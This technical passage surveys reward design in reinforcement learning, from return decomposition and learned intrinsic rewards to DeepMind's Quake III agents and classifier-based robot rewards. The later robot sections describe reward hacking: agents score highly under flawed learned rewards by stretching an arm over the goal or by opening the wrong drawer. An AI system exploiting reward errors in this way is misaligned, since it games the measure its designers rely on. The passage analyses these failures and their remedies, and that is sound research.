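The irrelevant coin can wrongly receive credit here too. Suppose every success in the data includes both the key and the coin, and every failure includes neither. A score of 1 for the key and 0 for the coin fits perfectly, but so does 0 for the key and 1 for the coin. With the second set of scores, a learner can earn the full reward for taking the coin and ignoring the door. A single failed episode with the coin alone would rule out that second set. Ren and colleagues point out that the data usually contain far fewer returns than steps, so many sets of scores can fit them.

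They also wanted to avoid scoring every step of a long episode each time the model trains. Their randomised version picks K of the T steps at random, adds up those scores and multiplies the sum by T/K. Take the five rewards from the key example, 0.2, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.3, and let K = 2. Picking steps 2 and 4 gives an estimate of 5/2 × 0.5 = 1.25, while picking steps 3 and 4 gives 0. The estimates average 1, which is correct, but their spread adds to the loss. Ren and colleagues prove that the addition equals

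T² × (variance of the scores) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

In the example, this comes to 0.90 for K = 1, 0.34 for K = 2 and 0 for K = 5. Five equal scores of 0.2 would also sum to 1 but add nothing to the loss for any K. The randomised method therefore pushes the scores towards an even spread, which is reasonable for a running robot, where every stride contributes, but unsuitable when a single action decides the result. Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. They report substantial improvements over earlier methods and found that the push towards even scores was crucial. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes the method as a trade-off between accuracy and the complexity of the decomposition.

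Uniform redistribution gives each step the average return of the recorded episodes that contain it. With K = 1 and episodes of equal length, the randomised method gives the same scores divided by T. Suppose the coin appears in eight successes and two failures, and the key in eight successes and four failures. The coin then gets 0.8 and the key 0.67, although only the key opens the door. A learner may also collect a high average several times by returning to the same state. The average falls as the resulting failures enter the data, but until then the learner is maximising the wrong total.

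### Features written by a language model

LaRe, the method in *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to narrow down what can earn credit. It gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. GPT-4o writes several programs that turn a state and action into a few measures of performance, then combines the programs into an improved one. For a running robot, the measures might be forward speed and energy use. LaRe runs the program on random states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the code works.

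A small neural network then combines the measures into a single reward for each step. LaRe trains this network by least squares on the returns, so GPT-4o chooses what to measure and the returns determine how much each measure counts. If the program ignores coins, they can't receive credit, but the network also can't account for anything important that the program leaves out. The automatic check won't detect such an omission because it only tests whether the program runs.

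Qu and colleagues report that LaRe outperformed earlier redistribution methods and, in some tasks, training on the true step-by-step rewards. This is possible because a true reward defines the goal but may not be the easiest signal to learn from.

LaRe's measures determine the rewards, so an error in the resulting scores can change which policy is best. TD-Gammon's expert features, by contrast, were only inputs to a forecast.

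| Method | Reward for each step | Do the rewards sum to the true return? |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER with the final correction | Change in predicted return | Always |
| RUDDER without the correction | Change in predicted return | Only if the final prediction is right |
| Least squares | Fitted score | Only if the fit is exact |
| Randomised decomposition | Fitted score, with a preference for even scores | Only if the fit is exact |
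| Uniform redistribution | Average return of episodes with that step | Generally not |
| LaRe | Fitted score based on GPT-4o's measures | Only if the fit is exact |

The fitted methods need an exact fit on every episode a policy might produce, including kinds that aren't in the data. In practice, they rely on a good enough fit and on retraining as the learner's behaviour changes.

### When results are nearly as informative as step rewards

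How good a fit is good enough depends on the data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner that has a fixed set of recorded episodes and knows only the total reward of each one. Their procedure fits step scores to half the episodes by least squares, uses those scores to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and then runs any standard learning method. They prove that, with high probability, the fitted scores misjudge a policy's expected return by at most a constant times

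H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes, and keeping the error the same when episodes are twice as long takes about eight times as many.

The factor C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that combination. The earlier worry was that the data would have to cover whole episodes. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two possible actions at each, where the actions don't affect the state and the data come from random choices. A policy that always takes the same action does so twice as often as the data at every step, so C is 2. But only about one in a million episodes in the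 data (1 in 2²⁰) would match the policy's complete episode.

Coverage of single steps is enough because errors have to cancel. If the fitted totals are right for the recorded episodes, any error accumulated before a state must be offset by the steps that follow. The same continuations can follow different routes to that state, so the error must be nearly the same for every route. The fitted total will therefore be nearly right for a new policy that joins one recorded route to a different recorded continuation.

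Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice, the reason is probably the learning algorithms rather than a basic lack of information in the results. This conclusion depends on coverage, which a fixed data set may lack.

### When results require exponentially more data

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that has to gather its own episodes. It both extends and limits an earlier result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who also co-wrote this paper. When some mixture of data could cover all the candidate policies reasonably well, learning from results needs at most about H times as many episodes as the known guarantee for step rewards. But Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which learning from results takes exponentially more data.

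The learner has to guess a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. Let x measure how close the guess is, with x = 1 for a perfect guess. As x rises, the reward for the first step rises and the reward for the second falls, and these changes cancel in the total until the guess is almost exactly right. The table uses the values from the proof.

| Closeness x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
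|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

A learner that sees both rewards can tell whether it is getting closer, and the number of episodes it needs grows roughly with d². A learner that sees only the total gets 0.67 on average for every wrong guess, however close it is. Because the average is the same, no predictor of the return could help, and the learner can do little better than try the directions one at a time. The construction allows about 1.5^(d/2) directions, or about 640 million for d = 100.

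The two papers are consistent because every direction in the hidden-direction task is a separate action, so no data set of reasonable size can cover them all. Real tasks probably fall between the extremes. A chess player who improves slightly wins slightly more often, while a learner guessing a password gets the same result from every wrong attempt.

Chen and colleagues also found that methods that fit step scores first and then choose a policy can get stuck on a worse action. In their example, the only important choice is between actions A and B at the second step. The true rewards are 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for A or 0.19 for B, so A is better by 0.01. A false set of scores gives 0 for the first step, then 0.38 for A or 0.39 for B. Both sets give B the correct total of 0.39. If the learner starts with B and adopts the false scores, it keeps choosing B and never tries A, whose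 true total of 0.40 would reveal the mistake.

The loss is only 0.01, but more episodes of the same kind won't remove it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the scores and the values together, favouring the most promising combination that fits the data. Their algorithm would then try A, because the true scores also fit the data and predict a total of 0.40. But in its general form, it requires an optimisation that takes too much computation for most practical use. A learner that sometimes acts at random would also avoid the problem, since trying A once and getting a total of 0.40 is enough to rule out the false scores if the results aren't noisy.

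## Quake III agents evolve their own rewards from match results

RUDDER and its successors evaluate step rewards by how closely they add up to the recorded returns. Another test is to train a learner on the rewards and see whether it wins. DeepMind used this test for programs, called agents, that play the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues describe the method in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). *Science* published the work in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

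The agents played Capture the Flag, two against two, on a new random map in each match. A player scores a capture by carrying the opposing team's flag back to their own base while their own team's flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the screen and acted 15 times a second, so a match lasted 4,500 steps.

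Agents that received only the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, learned nothing. Discounting probably contributed, because training multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a win one minute away counted for about a ten-thousandth of its value. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a run with weaker discounting, so the failure doesn't prove that results alone are useless in this game.

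### Thirteen events and their weights

Quake III already awards points for events during a match. The researchers' list of 13 events included picking up the flag, capturing it, tagging an opponent, and losing a flag to the other team, but not winning the match. Each agent had a weight for each event and received that weight as an internal reward whenever the event occurred.

The designers also chose the sign of every weight, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. The weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10, and training could only raise or lower each size by a fifth at a time, which never changes the sign. The agents therefore learned how much each event should count, but not which events might matter or whether they were good.

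Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) write in *Capture the Flag* that the agents learned "all from a single reinforcement signal per match". This describes how training set the weight of each reward, but the agents learned their behaviour from the rewards themselves, which were given for events that people had selected.

### How matches select the weights

Training had two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning improved each agent's policy to maximise

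w(e₁) + γw(e₂) + γ²w(e₃) + …

where w(e) is the weight of the event at a step, or zero if nothing happened. At the outer level, the procedure looked for weights w that made the resulting policy win matches.

The outer level used population-based training, which adjusts a learning system's settings while it learns. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes an "exploit" step that copies a better-performing member of the population and an "explore" step that randomly changes the copied settings. DeepMind trained 30 agents together and mostly matched them with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games.

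In a hypothetical example without discounting, agent A gets a reward of 4 for picking up the flag and 1 for capturing it, while agent B gets 0.5 for the pickup and 5 for the capture. Each agent could either grab the flag at every opportunity and often lose it on the way home, or make fewer attempts and protect the carrier.

| Style of play | Pick-ups | Captures | A's internal reward | B's internal reward |
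|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the flag often | 6 | 1 | 6 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 25 | 6 × 0.5 + 1 × 5 = 8 |
| Protect the carrier | 3 | 3 | 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15 | 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 5 = 16.5 |

Reinforcement learning moves A towards grabbing and B towards protecting the carrier. Both succeed by their own measure, and A even collects more internal reward, but B wins more matches. Suppose B's Elo rating reaches 1,100 while A's is 1,000. The procedure estimates how often a team of two Bs would beat a team of two As:

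1 / (1 + 10^(−2 × 100 / 400)) ≈ 0.76

The paper sets a 70% threshold for copying, but its wording is ambiguous. If it means that the stronger agent must have more than a 70% chance of winning, A now copies B's neural network, reward weights and learning settings. Each copied reward weight or setting then has a 5% chance of changing by 20%. If A's new capture weight changes from 5 to 6, A trains with that value for at least 1,000 games before it can change again. If A then wins more often than other agents, they may copy the 6. If A loses, a better agent's weights will replace its own.

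Credit assignment is still a problem at this level. A win rate doesn't show whether B won because of its capture weight, pick-up weight or learning rate, so A copies them all. A bad weight can spread through the population alongside good ones.

The weights changed in a sensible direction. Agents received a large reward for picking up the flag early in training, but this reward later shrank. The reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often late in training, as expected from the larger penalty. Some of the change may still be chance, since the weights of 30 agents that copy one another can drift in the same direction.

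### The agents against human players

Forty people experienced in first-person games played in a tournament that randomly mixed humans and agents as teammates and opponents. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Alphr's *Google DeepMind’s AI is becoming adept at team eSports* gives win probabilities of 74% for agent teams, 52% for strong humans and 43% for average ones. According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the agents passed average humans after about 100,000 training games and strong humans after about 180,000. The agents' rating eventually reached nearly 1,600, compared with 500 for random play.

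Fast reactions helped the agents, which responded to a newly visible opponent in less than half the time humans took. They also hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for humans. But agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, comparable to human reaction times, still lost only 21% of their games against strong players.

Two professional games testers also looked for weaknesses in the agents. On a single unfamiliar map, they learned within six hours to beat the agents consistently by studying and avoiding the agents' preferred routes. On random maps, they won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice.

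### What the evolved weights contributed

DeepMind's best-known comparison is with an agent that played against itself and received Quake's default points, such as 6 for a capture and 1 for a pick-up. That agent never reached the level of strong humans. But the full agent differed from it in several ways, including training against a population of opponents and using a network that worked at two speeds and had a separate memory.

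A better comparison changes only the rewards, with the population and the simpler network kept the same. Jaderberg and colleagues tested agents that differed in this way on "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents had trained on it.

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's points | 9 |
| Population with Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved weights | 23 |
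| Full agent | 37 |

Evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23. Fetch tests navigation and teamwork rather than winning, so the result is indirect evidence about matches. Some of the gain may also come from the designers' choices rather than evolution, because Quake's points assign zero to every bad event, whereas the evolved weights started with penalties for all of them. A version with fixed penalties would have shown how much evolution added.

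Automatic tuning of event rewards has also worked in simulated football. In *Emergent Coordination through Competition* (Lever, Merel and colleagues, 2019), agents progressed from random movement to chasing the ball, and then showed signs of cooperation.

### The optimal reward problem

It may seem odd to train an agent on anything other than what its designers want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the theoretical reason. They separate the reward a learner receives from its *fitness*, the designer's measure of how well it did. For a given learner and a given range of environments, the optimal reward is

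r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the full history of the learner's behaviour when it trains on r, and F is the fitness of that history. The history includes all the mistakes the learner makes along the way. A learner with unlimited time and computing power would have no need for a reward other than its fitness, but a limited one might do better with a different reward.

Their main example is a learner that lives for 75,000 steps in a small grid of rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst for a random period, and the learner can't eat while thirsty. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so water has no value of its own. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

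| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry learner therefore gets an extra penalty of 0.04 for also being thirsty. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward included such a penalty. The learner used Q-learning, which would eventually find the best policy with a food-only reward too, but the penalty makes drinking worthwhile before the learner has worked out that it leads to eating.

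The agent needed water in every lifetime, though the locations of food and water changed. The reward could therefore encode the need for water, while the learner's value function recorded where to find it. The Quake agents split the roles of reward and value function in a similar way. Maps changed with every match, and the event weights captured what usually helped across maps.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) develops the argument that a well-designed internal reward can compensate for a learner's limitations. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extends it to teams, where giving each member its own reward can produce better teamwork than one shared reward.

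Unlike potential-based shaping, an optimal reward may change which policy is best if the learner would never have found the original best policy anyway. This is a risk taken to get better results from a real learner.

### When the internal reward works against winning

Some of the hungry learner's 3,240 rewards penalized thirst so heavily that it was thirsty much less often but ate less. It performed best within a narrow range of thirst penalties, so knowing roughly what to reward was not enough.

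Another problem is that the Quake agents' table of weights has no entry for the score or the time remaining, so picking up the flag earns the same reward in the first minute as in the last ten seconds. Suppose a team leads by one capture with too little time left to score again, and the weights are 1 for picking up the flag and −2 for conceding a capture. If an agent attacks, it has a 50% chance of picking up the flag, but its team has a 30% chance of conceding. If it defends, the chance of conceding falls to 10%.

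| | Expected internal reward | Chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 | 30% |
| Defend | −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 | 10% |

The internal reward is higher for attacking, although defending is clearly better for winning. Lowering the pick-up weight to 0.7 would make the reward higher for defending here. But the same weight applies at the start of the match, when the team may need to attack, so there may not be a single weight that is right for both situations.

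Jaderberg and colleagues don't report testing how their agents protect a late lead, so this is a risk in the design and not an observed failure. Selection on match results should limit the risk, because an agent that often loses leads will fall in rating and eventually copy a better one. The shrinking pick-up reward suggests that the process can correct a weight that has stopped being useful. A learned reward that stays frozen, like some of those for robots, isn't corrected in this way.

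Selection can miss bad reward weights. If a bad weight makes an agent lose two more matches in every hundred against an otherwise equal opponent, its chance of winning stays close to 50%, well above the level at which it would have to copy the other agent. If the whole population has the same fault, no agent gains an advantage from it. Jaderberg and colleagues also mention that keeping a population diverse is difficult and that their outer process is greedy. It favours whatever wins now and may discard weights that would have led to better play later. The population can also share weaknesses that only outsiders exploit, as the games testers did, although the fault in that case was in the agents' routes and not necessarily in their rewards.

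### Improving the reward by gradient

Evolution learns about a weight by changing it at random and waiting for results, which is slow even for 13 numbers. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, calculate which way to change the reward instead. Their internal reward comes from a neural network with weights η (eta), and the policy has weights θ (theta). The method repeats two updates:

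θ′ = θ + α × (gradient of the task reward plus the internal reward)

η′ = η + β × (effect of θ′ on the task reward) × (effect of η on θ′)

The first line is ordinary policy learning with the internal reward added. The second uses the chain rule from calculus. Suppose raising a reward weight by 1 would raise a policy weight by 0.1 in the next update, and raising that policy weight by 1 would add 5 points to the game score. Raising the reward weight by 1 would then add about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, so with β = 0.01 the method raises it by 0.005. The method can do this for thousands of weights at once. Its drawback is that the calculation covers only one policy update, while the Quake procedure evaluated weights over at least 1,000 games.

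Zheng and colleagues added the method to A2C, a standard way of training a policy, and tested it on 15 Atari games. It improved the score in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine. These results somewhat favor the method, because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for the internal reward in each game and reported the best, while the baseline kept its default settings. In 13 of the games, the method also beat a simple bonus for staying alive.

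The second experiment is closer to the problem of sparse results. In five simulated robot tasks, the researchers gave the accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With no tuning for individual tasks, the internal reward clearly improved PPO's performance in four of the five, but made it worse for Ant, a four-legged robot. When they trained policies on the internal reward alone, the results were similar to those with both rewards in three tasks, better in one and worse in one. The internal reward therefore contained enough information to train a policy by itself, although the researchers still used the task reward to correct it throughout training.

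### Eight possible rewards for Pong

In a small study of Pong, the search had only eight possible rewards, so all of them can be examined. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the learner's own paddle. Each reward assigns 0 or 1 to each region, and at every step the learner gets the value for the region the ball is in. The researchers write each reward as three digits. For example, 010 gives the learner 1 only while the ball is between the paddles.

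They searched for the best reward for each of three goals. After every million steps of training, they tested the learners, discarded the worst reward for each goal and added new ones until they had tried all eight.

| Goal | Surviving reward |
|---|---|
| Score as many points as possible | 100 |
| Lose as many points as possible | 000 |
| Keep each rally going as long as possible | 110 |

The most interesting result is 110, the best reward for long rallies. Unlike 010, which a designer would probably choose, it also rewards the learner when the *opponent* misses. In effect, it penalises only the learner's own misses, which are the ones it can prevent. The result for losing, 000, is much less informative. It gives the learner no reward, so the learner learns nothing, but an untrained player loses nearly every point anyway. Several rewards did about equally well at losing, and the researchers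 broke ties at random.

Some of the evolved rewards also made training steadier than score-based rewards did, possibly because the agent received them on more steps. The study used eight candidates in one simple game, so it can't show how well the search would scale. It does show that the most obvious way to describe a goal may not be the reward that works best for reaching it.

### Learning the learning rule

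DeepMind has since applied a similar two-level process to the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) searched for update rules to replace those researchers had developed by hand, including the use of value functions. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale, using the experience of a population of agents in many environments.

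A learned reward changes what the learner is trained to maximise, while a learned rule changes how it adjusts its policy and predictions in response to rewards. In TD-Gammon, for instance, learning a reward would mean replacing the result z with points for hitting a piece or building a blockade, and still updating the weights with Tesauro's formula. A learned rule would replace that formula instead and leave z as the reward.

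The discovered rule also determines what the agent should predict. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions forecast large rewards and others forecast how random the agent's future choices would be. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the Disco57 rule scored 13.86 on Atari games, measured by the average of the middle half of its results, and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack, which is stronger evidence that the rule is generally useful than its Atari score. A second version, discovered in a more varied set of environments, did even better.

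A faulty learning rule can make an agent learn slowly or badly, but the reward still defines success. The distinction between rule and reward is less clear in practice. A rule that made a Quake agent more likely to grab flags after every update, whatever the result, would have much the same effect as a bonus for grabbing flags.

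## Robot rewards learned from examples of success and failure

Like the Quake agents, a robot often has only one reliable result to learn from, which is whether it completed the task. The Quake agents played 450,000 matches to learn which events to reward, but a robot arm can't practice that many times. A method that needs fewer attempts is to train a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones and use its output as a learned reward at every step.

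Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and the classifier estimates the probability that a camera image comes from a successful attempt. The estimate might be 0.1 when the hand is far from the drawer, 0.4 when it touches the handle and 0.8 when the drawer is half open. These estimates give the robot a dense training signal without a designer having to decide how many points touching the handle is worth.

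### How a robot can fool a success classifier

A classifier is only reliable on images like those in its training data. Suppose a robot has to push a cylinder to a goal, and the failed examples come from an arm moving at random. That arm rarely reaches across the table, so the classifier can separate successes from failures by the arm's position and ignore the cylinder. A robot trained on this reward can score highly by stretching its arm over the goal without bringing the cylinder there. Because the classifier's score is the reward, its error changes which behavior is optimal.

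*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early remedy, VICE. The user supplies only examples of the desired outcome, such as states with the cylinder at the goal. The method then repeatedly runs the robot, trains the classifier to tell the robot's states from the user's examples, and trains the policy on the updated classifier. If the robot stretches out its arm without the cylinder, those states become negative examples, and the classifier has to rely on another difference, such as where the cylinder is.

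The classifier's output has the form

D = p / (p + π)

where p is a learned score for a state and action, and π is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. If p is 0.6 and π is 0.2, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. If the policy later chooses the action with probability 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.

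Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that they trained only once, using states from a random policy as failures. They also trained robots on the true result, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs in simulation.

| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
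| Walk to a goal on four legs | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot ended up farther from its goal on average than its starting distance of 3 metres. VICE did better than training on the true result in two tasks, probably because its signal was denser. This advantage is convincing for the cylinder but not for the four-legged robot, whose results varied widely between runs.

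These figures come from a version of VICE in which the robot has to reach the goal at least once. Adding up the scores would reward it for lingering, so the method combines them as probabilities:

chance of success = p + (1 − p) × chance of success later

where p is now the estimated probability of success at the current step. Three steps at 0.5 give 0.875 instead of 1.5, and no amount of waiting can bring the total above 1. Waiting can still help, though. Ten steps at 0.3 give 0.97, because the formula treats each step as a fresh chance. If the 0.3 only reflects the classifier's doubt about one motionless scene, looking at the scene ten times should not raise the estimate.

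### DrS and the stages of a task

Once a policy matches the examples perfectly, a classifier of this kind can no longer distinguish the policy's behavior from the examples. It outputs 1/2 for everything, so it is useless for training another robot. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) aims to learn a reward on some objects and reuse it on others. It therefore trains the classifier with the robot's own successful attempts as positive examples and its failed attempts as negative ones. Old failures stay in the data, so the classifier can still separate success from failure after the robot has mastered the task.

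DrS also divides the task into stages. For opening a cabinet door, the robot has to grasp the handle, open the door far enough and then hold it still. Each stage has its own classifier. The classifier for stage k treats attempts that went beyond stage k as positive examples and attempts that got no further as negative ones. The reward for reaching a state in stage k is

R = k + ⅓ × tanh(classifier's score)

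The tanh function maps any score to a value between −1 and 1, so rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. A robot can therefore never get a higher reward per step by going back a stage, however wrong the classifiers are. When *DrS* added up the scores of all the classifiers instead, robots learned much worse.

This reward is given for being in a good state rather than for reaching a better one, so it can encourage the robot to wait, like the chess program that waits in a winning position. DrS uses a discount factor of γ = 0.8. A robot that stays just short of success and receives 2.33 per step therefore gets a total discounted reward of up to 2.33 / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 11.7. If the episode continues after success, finishing the task gives about 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15, so finishing is better. If success ended the episode, the robot would get 3 only once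 and would do better to wait.

### Reusing the reward on new objects

Mu and colleagues tested DrS in simulation on three families of tasks. They trained the classifiers alongside a robot on one set of objects, then froze the classifiers and used the resulting reward to train new robots from scratch on other objects.

| Task | Training objects | New objects | Stage markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and move it | 74 | about 1,600 | Grasped, near the goal, stationary |
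| Turn on a tap | 10 | 50 | Handle moving, handle at target angle |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 | Handle grasped, door open enough, door stationary |

In all three task families, robots learned better from the frozen learned rewards than from a reward equal to the stage number. *DrS* reports results comparable to hand-written rewards for moving objects and turning taps, but does not claim this for cabinet doors, where the classifiers had trained on only four examples.

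Several alternatives failed completely on the new objects. ORIL, which learns a reward from fixed data without trying anything in the environment, had no successes. Mu and colleagues think the robots exploited errors in the learned reward. A later version of VICE failed even on the training objects, although the researchers let it check the true success condition as often as it needed. They suggest it gave too little guidance early in an attempt because it only distinguished finished states from all others.

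Without stages, DrS produced a robot that, by the end of reward learning, succeeded about as often on the training objects as the full method's robot did, but its frozen reward couldn't be used to train new robots on new objects. A version of the older method that compares the robot with demonstrations had the same problem, even with stage rewards added. A learned reward can therefore work well for the policy trained alongside it and still be useless for training another. The single-stage version of DrS did work in two simpler tests, a small maze with its gates moved and a running robot with stiffer front legs.

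DrS depends on a small amount of hand design. The stage markers are rewards for subgoals, which Sutton and Barto warn against, and a designer has to decide that grasping the handle counts as progress. A robot that hooked the door open with one finger would get no credit for a grasp until the door was open enough. But the markers don't have to be precise. New robots learned about equally fast whether "near the goal" meant within 2.5, 5 or 10 cm.

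The markers are also much easier to write than a full reward. For cabinet doors, the hand-written reward took its designers over a month and had more than 100 lines of code and 20 adjustable settings. DrS needed two yes-or-no tests, written in seven lines with one setting. This comparison leaves out the 200 demonstrations from an already trained robot that DrS used for the same task.

### Success visitation matching

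Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, do without stage markers. Their reward for taking action a in state s is

r = outcome + λ × clip(log(w⁺ / w⁻))

The outcome is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The method estimates w⁺, how common this state and action are at this point in successful attempts, and w⁻, how common they are in failed ones. Clipping limits the logarithm to between −β and β, and λ sets its weight.

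Suppose 10 of a robot's first 100 attempts succeed, and it grasps a bowl by the rim in 3 of the successes and 9 of the failures. The ratio is (3/10) / (9/90) = 3. With λ = 0.05, a value used in the experiments, the grasp receives a reward of 0.05 × log 3 ≈ 0.055. The reward is positive because the grasp led to success 25% of the time, compared with 10% for all attempts. If half of all recorded attempts had succeeded, a grasp that worked 25% of the time would receive −0.055. As the overall success rate rises, a grasp must therefore succeed more often to receive a positive reward.

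Real robots rarely repeat exactly the same state, so counting doesn't work. Instead, the method trains a classifier f on equal numbers of examples from successes and failures, and uses f / (1 − f) to approximate the ratio w⁺ / w⁻. It adds each new attempt to the successes or failures, then updates the classifier.

Tsao and colleagues prove that if actions have predictable effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the chance of success. Their proof differs from the one for potential-based shaping because the extra rewards here don't cancel. Suppose the robot could still finish the task, but then drops the bowl out of reach. No successful attempt has continued from there, so every remaining step gets the lowest possible score, −λβ. If it had succeeded instead, each step would have scored at least that much, and the robot would also have earned the 1 for success.

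The guarantee fails when outcomes are partly random, because a throw that landed the bowl on the plate once may usually miss. It also assumes exact counts, but a neural network can give a high score to a state it has never seen and from which the robot cannot succeed.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Most of the experiments started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and sometimes succeeded. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, robots with the new reward reached average success rates above 80% in every group of tasks. They also learned faster than with the outcome alone or with several other learned rewards. On three harder kitchen tasks, they reached about 90%, while the other methods brought no improvement.

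Tsao and colleagues also trained a real arm to move a toy corn cob into a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person judged each result. With the learned reward, the arm succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. With the outcome alone, it didn't learn the first two at all. Each measurement used only 20 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between learning and not learning is large.

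A reward that kept adding new successes to its positive examples worked better than a variant whose positive examples came only from the robot's first attempts. Each of the 16 kitchen tasks had 20 first attempts, and on one task the starting policy succeeded only 1% of the time. The chance that all 20 attempts failed on that task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the variant probably often had no successes to learn from. The variant also counted later successes as negative examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adding new positive ones. When both methods started with 200 successful demonstrations on two simpler tasks, updating the successes made essentially no difference.

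Language-model researchers often estimate the value of a step by continuing from it many times. Tsao and colleagues reject this approach for robots because nobody can put the world back exactly as it was after each attempt. Their method needs only one result from each attempt.

### What can go wrong with a frozen reward

If a robot finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as high, success visitation matching corrects the error, because the resulting failures lower that state's score. A frozen classifier would keep scoring the state as high. DrS limits this error by measuring the stages, including success, on each new object, so only the part of the reward within a stage is frozen.

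*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one in the simple environment where it was trained, but relied on a misleading cue. In a changed environment, it would have led the learner to an object that destroyed the goal. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found that rewards learned from people's preferences can also fail to train a new policy from scratch, and they recommended testing for this directly.

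Such failures can be avoided. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Longer training gives a policy more chances to find the remaining errors in the reward.

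A frozen reward can also reinforce a mistake while the robot improves at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores robot videos against an instruction. They compared these rewards with the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, then tested the trained policies on a real arm.

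| Training reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| True completion | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

Robometer scored a success higher than an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. This problem was not visible in the success rate, which looked good, or in Robometer's overall accuracy. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved very little.

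Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. Under the best such policy, each outcome's frequency is its starting frequency times e^(score / temperature), rescaled so that all the frequencies sum to 1. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong drawers 0.55 and other failures 0.1, with a temperature of 0.5. Their frequencies then change from 17%, 14% and 69% to 31%, 23% and 46%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores less than success, because it mostly replaces attempts that score far lower.

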